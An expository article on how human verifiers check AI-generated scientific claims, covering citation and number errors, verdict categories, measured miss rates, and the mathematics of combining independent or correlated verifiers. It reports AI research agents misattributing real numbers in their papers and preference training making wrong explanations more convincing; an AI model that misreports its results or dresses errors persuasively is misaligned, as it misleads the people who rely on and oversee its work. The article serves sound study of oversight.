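# Independent human fact-checking of AI-generated scientific claims: how many verifiers are needed and what independence requires

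## What is being checked, by whom, and what counts as a missed error

In independent human fact-checking of AI-generated scientific claims, someone who did not produce a claim compares it with evidence before others rely on it. Journals already send manuscripts to peer reviewers, and nurses check each other's drug doses. Such checking is harder to keep up now that AI systems survey literatures, run experiments and draft whole papers. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) describes a bottleneck in which machines generate hypotheses quickly but experts still test them slowly, by hand. Fluent wording does not show that a claim has been tested, because developers tune language models on human ratings, which, as the paper points out, rewards output that looks correct to the rater.

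The unit being checked is the claim, a single statement that evidence can show to be right or wrong. The verifier is the person who checks it and gives a verdict.

### One sentence, five checks

A verifier may have to check a citation, a number and an inference in a single sentence. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check the output of "deep research" systems, AI tools that search the web and write long surveys with references. In a report on student engagement in second-language learning, a specialist marked one such sentence contradictory. It cited a study of students' emotions and stated that hope, enjoyment and other positive emotions correlated with higher engagement (r = 0.798, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation), while anxiety and other negative emotions reduced participation.

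The easiest thing to check is whether a cited study exists. A verifier cannot assume that it does. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Galactica, a language model trained on some 48 million papers and other scientific texts, still fabricated references. Invented citations have since appeared in published papers. A search of a bibliographic database will usually show whether a study exists.

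The verifier then has to open the study and check whether it contains the finding. *DeepSciVerify* (2026), a proposal for automating this step, calls it claim–citation alignment. The alignment fails in the emotions case because the researchers treated achievement emotions as one construct and did not separate the positive from the negative. A verifier can easily accept such a source because it is on the right topic. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), AI judges scored a source's relevance separately from its factual support, and they disagreed about relevance most often when the topic matched but the facts did not.

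Human checkers can also miss a claim that is broader than its evidence. SciFact, a dataset of expert-written scientific claims paired with abstracts, includes the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer and labels it "true". The paired abstract compares 1,577 women with breast cancer and 1,513 without, and reports no convincing link for the gene's common variants. For one rare mutation, it gives an odds ratio of 2.26 (confidence interval 0.99 to 5.15). The claim extends the finding on common variants to the whole gene, and Huang and colleagues reversed its label.

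Fact-checkers need to confirm what a number measures as well as whether it appears in the source. The figure 0.798 does appear in the emotions study, but there it describes the association between achievement emotions taken together and emotional engagement. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found the same fault throughout papers by AI research agents, which run their own experiments and write up the results. They compared 256 numbers with the agents' files and excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 53 lacked proper support. Only 6 of those had no source anywhere in the files. The other 47 were real values reported as something else: a standard deviation given as a mean, the baseline model's score credited to the new method, one run's result presented as the average of three. One paper reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57,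 but the matching value in the files was a timing of 1.57 seconds.

Someone who searches the files for a number and stops when it turns up would accept between 87% and 95% of these errors. The verifier has to ask which experiment produced the number. (The 53 in 211 is not an error rate for such papers, since the sample over-represents numbers that an automatic checker had already certified.)

Even if the study had separated the emotions and the number had been right, "reduced participation" would still be a causal claim based on a correlation, so the verifier must also check whether the conclusion follows. Huang and colleagues accept an inference only if it is transparent and logically valid. The verifier must also check whether the underlying work is sound, which a correct citation does not establish. Alfaqeeh and colleagues acknowledge that their method can trace a number to the run that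 produced it but does not show that the experiment was sound.

What remains is whether the wider literature agrees, and for this the verifier has to leave the cited source behind.

### Supported, true and inconclusive

Another SciFact claim is that medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The 2011 study behind it supports this, finding that current users had 0.83 times the risk of non-users. Huang and colleagues rechecked the claim and found newer work with longer follow-up, including a 2024 study, that reports a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A verifier who reads only the 2011 paper will pass the claim without seeing this reason to doubt it. But the newer evidence does not conclusively refute the claim, because it includes broader conditions such as hypertension,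 while the claim covers only serious events.

"Supported by the cited source" and "true" are therefore different verdicts. A system can faithfully report a document that is itself false, a case that *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) lists as a wrong answer with a correct citation. A claim can also be roughly true when its cited source doesn't support it. One of the reports in Huang and colleagues' collection stated that 75% of American participants in a trial called PILLAR preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills, and cited a company press release. The press release exists, but it covers other groups of patients and mentions neither PILLAR nor the 75%. The specialist marked the claim contradictory but noted that other studies had found similar preference rates, so the gist may well be right even though the sentence as written is wrong.

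For the verdicts themselves, Huang and colleagues use these definitions:

- *Supported*: sources cover every factual element of the sentence, and no equally credible source contradicts any of it.
- *Contradictory*: a reliable source refutes at least one element, and no equally strong evidence backs that element.
- *Inconclusive*: nothing refutes the sentence, but at least one element lacks direct support, or the evidence conflicts without a clear resolution.
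- *None*: the sentence makes no checkable claim, as with headings, opinions and plans for future work.

One bad element is enough to fail the whole sentence, but other schemes are less strict. *ResearcherBench* (2025), a test of deep research systems, instructs its AI judge to answer "yes" if the source contains the facts "entirely or partially". The emotions sentence could pass under that rule because its 0.798 figure is in the study. *SemanticCite* (2025) criticizes labels that offer only "supports" or "refutes" because they don't show degrees of support.

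"Inconclusive" is the verdict most open to misreading, because it can describe either the state of knowledge or only the verifier's search. One report called reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the most promising approach to scheduling projects in unpredictable conditions. The specialist marked the claim inconclusive after finding recent reviews that described the method as promising, but no systematic comparison that put it ahead of its rivals. That verdict described the state of knowledge. But a verifier who finds no supporting paper has not shown that none exists, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* cautions, and *ResearcherBench* includes pages that fail to load under "unknown". Reading "not verified" as "false" would have been wrong more often than right in two samples of numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' automatic checker could not certify, since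 human annotators traced 57% to a proper source in one sample and 72% in the other.

For scoring, Huang and colleagues merge inconclusive and contradictory claims into a single class, "unsupported". This suits someone deciding what to publish, since neither kind of claim should be published as written. But the error count then includes inconclusive claims as well as false ones, so anyone comparing error rates between studies has to know whether each study counted all unsupported claims or only false ones.

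### Counting misses and false alarms

A claim is either wrong or correct, and a verifier either flags it or passes it, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below come from *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026), which examined claims that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had made with YouTube videos as its sources. The checker was another AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast, and a human annotator's labels served as the standard. The arithmetic is the same for a human verifier.

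| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 39 | 3 | 42 |
| Passed | 7 | 52 | 59 |
| Total | 46 | 55 | 101 |

The *detection rate*, d, is the share of wrong claims that the checker flags, here 39 of 46, or 85%. The *miss rate*, m = 1 − d, is the share of wrong claims that it passes, here 7 of 46, or 15%. The *false alarm rate*, f, is the share of correct claims that it flags, here 3 of 55, or about 5%. The checker agreed with the annotator on 90% of the claims, but that figure doesn't show that most of its mistakes were wrong claims it passed.

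*Error prevalence*, p, is the share of claims that are wrong before any check. It can't be estimated from the table, because the researchers deliberately balanced the sample to include similar numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Across all 11,943 claims in the audit, the unsupported share ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on which of three AI judges assessed them. Much of that spread came from differences in how harshly the judges treated overstatement. Huang and colleagues report that 27.0% of claims were unsupported, excluding errors they had planted, but this figure may not reflect p either, because they deliberately sampled claims that were central to a report or that an automatic checker had marked as doubtful.

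If a verifier checks every claim, and someone then corrects every flagged error without adding new ones, the number of errors that survive is

errors left = number of claims × error prevalence × miss rate.

If 10% of the claims in a hypothetical 300-claim report are wrong, a verifier with the 15% miss rate in the table would leave 300 × 0.10 × 0.15, or between 4 and 5, of the 30 errors. A verifier with a 40% miss rate would leave 12. If the verifier has time to check only a random share s of the claims, the errors in the unchecked claims also remain, and the number left is the number of claims × p × (1 − s × d), where p is the error rate and d is the detection rate. Checking half the report at a detection rate of 85% would leave about 17 errors, so checking a sample carefully can leave more errors than checking every claim less carefully.

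False alarms are not part of the relation, but they take up time. In the same report, a verifier with the table's rates would flag about 25 wrong claims and about 15 correct ones. More than a third of the flags would be mistaken, compared with 3 in 42 in the table, only because wrong claims are rarer in the report than in the balanced sample.

What counts as a miss depends on the unit being checked and the standard of comparison. If the unit is the sentence, a verifier who objects to "reduced participation" but doesn't notice that 0.798 belongs to something else is credited with a detection, despite missing one of the errors. The standard of comparison is usually another person's judgment, which can also be wrong. When an annotator for Alfaqeeh and colleagues relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, 5 of the labels changed, all of them towards "wrong source". Some of the false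 alarms a study records may therefore be real errors that the annotator missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by secretly placing known errors, called *seeded errors*, in the material.

### Who the author is

It is not obvious whom a checker of AI-generated text should be independent from, because a model produces the words, a person prompts it and edits the result, and an institution may put its name on the cover. In January, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations for medical journals. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* bars listing chatbots as authors, since a chatbot can't answer for whether a paper is accurate, honest and original. The committee holds humans responsible and tells them to review and edit the output carefully.

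That rule settles who is responsible for a mistake. For the purpose of checking, "author" has to be defined more broadly, to include the AI system, the person who ran it and edited its output, and the organisation responsible for the text. The review that ICMJE requires is useful, but the person who does it also chose the prompt and decided which sentences to keep, so it is the author's own check and someone else has to provide an independent verdict.

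### How many verifiers, and how independent

Once a text is written, its length and error prevalence are fixed, but an organisation can still change the miss rate. The natural way to lower it is to add checkers. How many are needed, and how independent they must be of the author and of each other, seem like questions that can be settled separately.

The number of verifiers needed depends on how independent they are. Suppose two verifiers each miss 40% of the 30 wrong claims, or 12 apiece. If both miss the same 12, all 12 errors remain after the second check. That could happen if both read only the abstracts, or if both worked from the AI's own summary of its sources. If their misses are unrelated, the second verifier catches 60% of the 12 errors the first missed, leaving about 5. A third verifier with the same miss rate would reduce the count to about 2 if all three missed errors independently,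 but would leave it at 12 if all three had the same blind spot. The verifiers' individual records can't show whether their misses overlap, and neither can their agreement with each other. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues saw second annotators from slightly different specialties defer to the first, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more correct. Independence alone is not enough either, since a single verifier with no tie to the author still misses 12 errors.

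## How many errors one verifier misses

The 40% miss rate in the last example was hypothetical, but experiments suggest that it is close to the real rate. Huang and colleagues hid false claims among the AI-written sentences that specialists were checking, and the specialists probably missed between 28% and 47% of the false claims. Peer reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, missed about two-thirds of the major errors that researchers had planted in three manuscripts, although they were asked to judge whole papers rather than check each claim.

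### Where a check breaks down

A verifier has to choose a claim, find its source, read the source, compare it with the claim and reach a verdict. They miss any error in a claim they don't choose. If they get each of the other four steps right 90% of the time, they get all four right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴) and can miss a wrong claim the rest of the time. A failed step can still lead to the right verdict. For example, a verifier who can't find a source will often mark the claim unsupported, which counts as a detection if the claim is wrong and a false alarm if it is correct.

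The choice of claims matters because nobody checks them all. A deep research report can contain hundreds of checkable statements, and in a pilot study Huang and colleagues found that checking a single hard one could take hours. For their main study they sampled about 40 claims per report, favouring claims that were central or that an AI checker doubted. In their example quotas, three-quarters of the sample comes from the two highest of five importance levels and none from the lowest. This is a sensible use of expert time, but it leaves most errors in background sentences unexamined, and a human is less likely to check a false claim that the AI checker accepted.

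Tracing a claim to its source can require reading beyond the paper that the report cites. One AI-written report stated that some researchers train dedicated reward models, which learn to score other models' output, to evaluate long texts. The cited paper attributes such a model to an earlier team, but that team had used existing language models as judges instead of training a reward model. An AI checker relied on the cited paper and accepted the claim, while a human annotator checked the original work and rejected it.

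Verifiers are less reliable when they are tired or reading unfamiliar material. Annotators in the pilot concentrated well on the first several claims but got worse as the session went on. They were also slower and less accurate just outside their specialty. A researcher who trained language models by reinforcement learning and one who worked on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering, each had trouble with a report on the other's topic. Faculty members often paid less attention to fine detail, so Huang and colleagues recruited current PhD students.

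Comparison is hardest when a sentence contains one wrong element among several right ones. Another report named three question sets used to test a research agent called DeepResearcher and described them as "multi-hop", meaning that the agent must combine several facts to answer. All three are used, but researchers generally treat one, Natural Questions, as a set of single-fact questions. The AI checker passed the report's sentence too. Human annotators also make comparison mistakes. Huang and colleagues re-examined 29 of 188 claims from SciFact, the dataset of expert-written claims, because their AI checker disagreed with the labels. In 12 of the 29, they concluded that the paired abstract did not back up the label. They did not recheck the 159 claims on which the checker and dataset agreed, so there may be more labeling errors.

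A verifier may be unable to reach a verdict even with the evidence available. For the other 17 disputed claims, experts compared the dataset's evidence with the AI checker's, without knowing which was which. In 7 cases they were not confident enough to choose.

### Specialists checking AI reports without help

In the first round of their main study, Huang and colleagues measured how well specialists check claims without advice from an AI checker. The specialists were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper in the relevant area and had experience as a reviewer. Each wrote six research questions, and three deep research systems, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, answered two apiece. Each specialist then picked the report from each system that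 they felt most confident checking. This produced 15 reports, implying five specialists with three reports each, and a test set of 621 claims.

Among the 621, the researchers hid 143 claims whose correct verdicts they already knew. Of these, 23 were narrow statements with explicit citations, which an AI model and then a person had confirmed as correct against the source. The researchers made the other 120 by altering genuine sentences from the reports to imitate the kinds of mistakes they had seen AI systems make in the pilot.

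The alterations were small. In a report on antibiotic resistance in soil, the researchers swapped the names of two cited studies, so that each finding was attributed to the wrong study. In another passage, they changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A third sentence originally listed grit among the factors associated with the listening scores of 245 people learning languages on Duolingo. In the altered version, grit was the primary factor, and motivation and age had little influence.

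The specialists gave the right verdict on 60.8% of the hidden claims (87 of 143), and they missed many of the errors while reporting high confidence in their verdicts. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because they knew that the batches contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing. They also appear to have spent something like 25 minutes on each claim. The whole project took more than 400 hours of expert work, and the first round accounted for about two-thirds of the effort on these claims. About a month after the annotation ended, the researchers showed the specialists the hidden claims and explained how they had made them, and the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the labels.

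Both misses and false alarms lower accuracy, so 60.8% accuracy does not mean a 39.2% miss rate. Accuracy also depends heavily on the mix of claims. Someone who marked all 143 claims "unsupported" without reading them would have scored 84%, because 120 were false.

Although the 60.8% figure doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake, the counts put limits on both. The hidden claims have only two possible labels, supported and unsupported. If the specialists wrongly flagged *w* of the 23 correct claims, they judged 23 − *w* of them correctly, and the rest of their 87 correct verdicts must be errors that they caught:

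errors caught = 87 − (23 − *w*) = 64 + *w*.

| Correct claims wrongly flagged | Planted errors caught | Detection rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 23 | 64 of 120 | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| 6 of 23 | 70 of 120 | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| 12 of 23 | 76 of 120 | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| 23 of 23 | 87 of 120 | 72.5% | 27.5% |

The last row is hard to believe because it requires that specialists rejected every correct claim. Unless they rejected more than half of the correct claims, they missed at least 37% of the planted errors.

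The same specialists would have much higher accuracy on an ordinary mix of claims. Of the test claims that were not planted errors, 27% were unsupported. Verifiers who matched the first row of the table, missing 46.7% of errors and raising no false alarms, would be 87% accurate on that mix. An organisation that knows only its verifiers' accuracy therefore knows little about how many errors they miss.

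With 143 claims, the 60.8% estimate also has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way from chance alone. The true uncertainty is larger because a few people produced all the verdicts, so one weak or tired specialist could have noticeably changed the result.

It is less clear whether the planted errors were harder or easier to catch than the errors AI systems make unprompted. Huang and colleagues modelled them on real mistakes, but they also designed them to look credible. In two of the three examples they print, the altered sentence has lost the web link that the original carried. If the specialists saw the sentences in that form, they had to work out which study was meant before they could check anything. On the other hand, most verifiers will not have chosen the reports they feel surest about or have pay that depends on passing a hidden test. (The specialists did better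 in later rounds, when they could weigh an AI checker's evidence against their own.)

### Peer reviewers and planted errors

Medical journals were planting errors in manuscripts long before AI systems wrote any. In a 1998 trial by Godlee and colleagues, the *BMJ*'s reviewers received a manuscript with deliberate errors. The trial tested whether signing their reports or knowing who wrote the manuscript made a difference. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) includes the trial in its meta-analysis.

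*What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial at the same journal, with 607 reviewers. The manuscripts were three published reports of randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. The researchers removed the authors' names and added nine major and five minor errors to each. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and about 3 in the third, so they missed roughly 66% to 71%. They did worse on the minor errors, finding between 0.85 and 1.09 of the five, according to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022), a commentary on the weaknesses of established journals.

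Some reviewers were clearly much better than others, so these averages are a poor guide to any one reviewer's miss rate. For the first paper, the standard deviation of individual reviewers' counts was 1.9 errors. If all reviewers had been equally good and differed only by luck, it would have been at most about 1.4.

Reviewers noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other error, but many still missed it. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

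Reviewers also miss many problems in real manuscripts. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. Those deficiencies were in the original manuscripts, so the use of artificial errors in other studies doesn't fully explain the low detection rates.

However, peer reviewers do a different job from claim checkers. Del Mar and Hoffmann (2015), in *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, advise reviewers who find a truly fatal flaw to stop, report it and say that they did not review the rest. A *BMJ* reviewer who worked this way could have found one planted error, recommended rejection and been counted as missing the other eight. This probably lowered the recorded number of errors found somewhat. But the reviewers who did not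 recommend rejection had not stopped at a fatal flaw, and they found fewer errors than those who did recommend it, so many of them seem not to have noticed the errors.

Peer reviewers may also not know what editors want from them. Del Mar and Hoffmann describe a survey in which reviewers of randomised trials rated checking that the conclusions matched the results as one of their most important tasks. Editors ranked it much lower, and mainly wanted to know whether the reviewer recommended publication and whether the topic was important. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites another survey, in which 56% of reviewers said they lacked guidance on how to review.

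A verifier who only has to say whether the evidence supports one sentence has a much clearer task than a peer reviewer, and should miss fewer errors. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study did miss fewer, but they also faced different errors in different fields, so the instructions alone can't explain the gap. Claim checking is also harder in some ways. A reviewer can spot biased randomisation by reading the manuscript, but a verifier can't tell from the sentence alone that two cited studies have been swapped.

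The *BMJ* trial, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), tested whether training improves reviewing. It compared untrained reviewers with others who either attended a workshop or received a self-teaching package. Both kinds of training covered what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. Soon afterwards, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group, according to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open publishing in the life sciences. Six months later the benefit was no longer apparent. Training therefore brought a small, short-lived improvement, and Houghton's statement that it brought no significant improvement is too strong.

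Later reviews of the evidence also found little or no benefit from training. A Cochrane systematic review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve error detection, and Bruce and colleagues found that it did not improve the quality of review reports. Training may raise reviewers' confidence more than their performance. Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017), in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, gave junior neurologists manuscripts with ten deliberate errors each and assigned half of them a mentor. The mentored doctors were more likely to say that the exercise had improved their understanding of research methods, but their reviews were not measurably better.

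None of these courses taught people to check individual claims against sources, and one that did might work better. But a short course in critical appraisal is unlikely to reduce the share of errors a verifier misses from 40% to 10%.

### Errors in fluent text

A hesitant sentence or a muddled derivation can prompt a verifier to look again. Language models may produce fewer of these warning signs because their training rewards output that looks correct to human raters. Most of the recent evidence that this makes errors harder to catch comes from AI raters, and the only study of people was small.

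Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether a model's reasoning helps readers recognise a wrong answer. They took 40 competition-level mathematics problems that a model had answered, half of them wrongly, and recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test. Each student judged 16 answers, eight of them with the model's reasoning. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it.

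The students gave 152 verdicts in each condition, so the difference is only four verdicts, too few to show that the explanations did harm. But the explanations also had no visible benefit, even though a worked solution should make a wrong answer easier to catch by letting the reader look for the faulty step. Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether or not it was right.

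The researchers then used AI models as raters to compare stages of a model's training. One test used Tulu 3.1, a small open model, on primary-school arithmetic problems. The researchers took wrong answers that a rater had accepted when it saw the answer alone, and measured how often raters rejected them after seeing Tulu's explanation. Raters rejected 71.7% of these answers when Tulu had learned only from example answers, but 60.2% after the next stage of training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer. Across seven models, Zhu and colleagues found that the more accurate ones tended to give explanations that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because of their explanations for wrong answers.

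They suggest that preference training makes explanations of wrong answers more convincing. But a better model also makes fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may be subtler, which would produce the same pattern. Either way, the errors left in a better model's output are harder for a verifier to spot. It is uncertain how far this applies to human verifiers, because the AI raters agreed only moderately with the students when both saw the explanations (a score of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and none of the tasks involved checking a scientific claim against a paper.

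Citation errors can also be hard to see because much of the sentence is true. The mislabelled numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in AI-written papers were mostly real values attached to the wrong quantity. A verifier can't detect that kind of error from the style, however carefully they read.

### When errors are rare

The specialists, students and peer reviewers all checked material full of errors, and a good AI-written report may have far fewer. In Huang and colleagues' test set, the 120 planted errors and the naturally unsupported claims together made up about 41% of the total. Half of the answers in the mathematics study were wrong, and each *BMJ* manuscript contained nine major errors.

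People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. This is the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues showed it in 2005 with visual search, in which people look for a target in a cluttered image, much as a baggage screener looks for a weapon. A common explanation is that people who keep finding nothing stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

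A verifier might similarly skim the fortieth source after the first thirty-nine have all supported their claims. But checking a claim is slower and more deliberate than scanning an image, so the effect may not be the same size as in visual search. The tiredness that Huang and colleagues saw in their pilot is a separate problem, because long sessions tire people even when errors are common.

If the effect does carry over, a verifier's miss rate rises as error prevalence falls, so a better AI system reduces the errors that survive checking by less than it reduces the errors it makes. In the earlier 300-claim example, 10% of the claims were wrong, and a verifier with a 40% miss rate left 12 of the 30 errors. If a better system cuts the prevalence to 2%, 6 claims are wrong before the check. Between 2 and 3 of them would survive at the same miss rate, but between 3 and 4 would survive if the miss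 rate rose to 60%. At that higher rate, the reader would still meet almost a third as many errors as before, even though the system makes only a fifth as many.

The conditions for such an effect are already present in some AI-assisted research. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of AI agents to work on optimisation theory and the physical sciences. Within weeks the agents had written so much that the researchers estimate a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Whoever checks the rest will expect to find very few errors and may well be in a hurry. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

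Finding no errors is also weaker evidence that a text is correct when the verifier's miss rate is high. If a text contains *k* errors and a verifier misses each with probability *m*, independently of the others, the chance of missing them all is *m*<sup>*k*</sup>. A verifier with a 40% miss rate will miss a single error 40% of the time and will miss all of three errors about 6% of the time. So one careful reading that finds nothing is fairly good evidence that the text does not contain many unrelated errors, but weak evidence that it does not contain one. The evidence is weaker still if the errors are all of a kind that this verifier tends to overlook.

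## How the number of missed errors falls as verifiers are added

If two verifiers miss errors independently, the share of errors that both miss is the product of their miss rates. Verifiers who work in the same way tend to miss the same errors, so the share that both miss is larger than this product.

All the calculations use the same example, a report with 200 claims, of which 20 are wrong and 180 are correct. Each verifier checks every claim. The detection rate *d* is 60%, roughly that of the specialists who checked AI-written reports, so the miss rate *m* is 40%. The false alarm rate *f* of 5% is an assumption. As before, someone corrects every flagged error without adding new ones.

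### Independent verifiers

Under the *any-flag rule*, a single flag is enough to hold a claim back. A wrong claim gets through only if every verifier misses it. If each of *k* verifiers does so with probability 1 − *d*, independently of the others, then

combined miss rate = (1 − *d*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A correct claim gets through only if nobody flags it, which happens with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so

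combined false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If independent verifiers have different miss rates, the share of errors they all miss is the product of those rates. For example, if one verifier misses 40% of errors and another misses 20%, they both miss 8%.

| Verifiers | Errors left | False alarms | Errors caught by the last verifier added | False alarms added by that verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
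| 1 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 17.6 | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 25.7 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 33.4 | 0.8 | 7.7 |

Each verifier catches 60% of the remaining errors, so each one added catches far fewer new errors than the one before but raises about as many new false alarms. The second verifier raises fewer than two false alarms for each additional error caught, and the fourth raises about ten.

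These figures are averages, so a report with an expected 1.3 errors left may have none or several. With three verifiers, the chance of catching all 20 errors is (1 − 0.064)<sup>20</sup>, or about 27%, if the misses on different claims are also unrelated. It takes six verifiers to raise that chance above 90%.

### Majority votes

Under the *majority rule*, a claim is held back only if more than half of the verifiers flag it. With three verifiers, a wrong claim gets through if at least two miss it, which has probability *m*³ + 3*m*²(1 − *m*) = 0.352. That leaves 7.0 errors, only slightly fewer than the 8 that one verifier leaves, but false alarms fall from 9 to 1.3. With two verifiers, both must flag a claim to hold it back, so 12.8 errors get through, more than with one verifier.

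The case for majority voting usually rests on the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is independently right more than half the time, a majority of three is right more often than a single voter, and the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. If each is right less than half the time, the majority does worse than a single voter, and the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, prove the same results for computer programs that vote on an answer.

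A verifier's chance of being right is different for wrong claims and correct ones. On correct claims it is 95%, far above one half, so voting removes most of the false alarms. On wrong claims it is only 60%. Going from one verifier to a majority of three lowers the miss rate by

*m* × *d* × (*d* − *m*),

which is only 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.048. Larger majorities improve just as slowly. It takes 25 verifiers voting by majority to leave fewer errors than two verifiers leave under the any-flag rule.

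When *d* is below one half, *d* − *m* is negative and a majority vote catches fewer errors than a single verifier. Three verifiers who each catch 30% of errors, about the rate at which the *BMJ*'s reviewers found planted major errors, catch only 21.6% by majority vote. Under the any-flag rule, the same three would catch 65.7%. The majority rule does worse because it discards flags raised by only one verifier, which are often right in such a group.

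The any-flag rule also holds back many correct claims. If an organisation deleted every claim that any of three verifiers flagged, it would remove about 26 correct claims along with about 19 wrong ones. It can instead give the flagged claims to an *adjudicator*, who compares the verifiers' evidence and settles the disagreement. But adjudicators make mistakes too, and one who wrongly cleared 10% of the flagged errors would let about 1.9 back in, more than the 1.3 that all three verifiers had missed.

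### Correlated misses

Now suppose that two verifiers tend to miss the same errors. For each wrong claim, record a 1 if a verifier misses it and a 0 if not. The correlation *r* between the two verifiers' records is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If both verifiers have miss rate *m*, each record has variance *m*(1 − *m*), so a correlation of *r* adds *r* times that amount to the chance that both miss:

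chance that both miss = *m*² + *r* *m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.3, the chance that both verifiers miss an error is 0.16 + 0.072 = 0.232, so together they leave 4.6 errors instead of the 3.2 they would leave if their misses were independent. Dividing this chance by *m* gives the second verifier's miss rate on the errors that the first one missed, *m* + *r*(1 − *m*), or 58%. The second verifier's miss rate across all the errors is still 40%.

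The correlation between pairs doesn't determine what a third verifier will do. That takes an assumption about how the chance of a miss varies from claim to claim. The *beta-binomial model*, a common choice, gives each wrong claim its own miss probability, drawn from a bell-shaped, skewed or U-shaped curve depending on *m* and *r*. The verifiers then miss that claim independently of each other, each with that probability. If *j* verifiers have all missed a claim, the next one misses it with probability

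(*m*(1 − *r*) + *j* *r*) / (1 − *r* + *j* *r*).

In the example, this is 58% for the second verifier, 68% for the third and 74% for the fourth. The table gives the errors left under the any-flag rule for several values of *r*.

| Correlation *r* | Two verifiers | Three verifiers | Five verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
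| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

At *r* = 0.3, three verifiers do about as well as two independent ones, and it takes seven to do better than three independent ones. An organisation that assumed independence would expect five verifiers to leave 0.2 errors undetected, but they would leave nine times as many.

Correlation has a small benefit if it also affects false alarms, because several verifiers then object to the same correct claims. With *r* = 0.3 for false alarms as well, three verifiers hold back about 19 correct claims instead of 26 under the any-flag rule. But the majority rule loses much of its advantage, as it misses 7.6 errors and its false alarms rise from 1.3 to 6.1.

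### Why verifiers who never meet still miss the same errors

If some errors are harder to catch than others, verifiers' misses can be correlated even when the verifiers don't talk to each other or see each other's work. Eckhardt and Lee worked this out for safety-critical software, such as flight control, where several teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes the majority answer. Engineers had hoped that separately written programs would fail independently, as separate pieces of hardware often do.

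Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the problem with two similar coins. Under one condition each lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time. The chance of two tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, compared with 0.25 if the results were independent. The coins don't affect each other, but seeing one land tails makes it more likely that the condition favours tails.

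For verifiers, the condition is the claim. Let θ be the share of all possible verifiers who would miss a particular wrong claim. Two verifiers picked at random, working separately, both miss it with probability θ². Averaged over all the wrong claims, the chance that both miss is

average of θ² = *m*² + variance of θ.

The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every error is equally hard to catch. Eckhardt and Lee prove the corresponding result for programs, which fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Comparing this expression with the earlier one gives *r* = variance of θ / (*m*(1 − *m*)), so any spread in difficulty produces a positive correlation.

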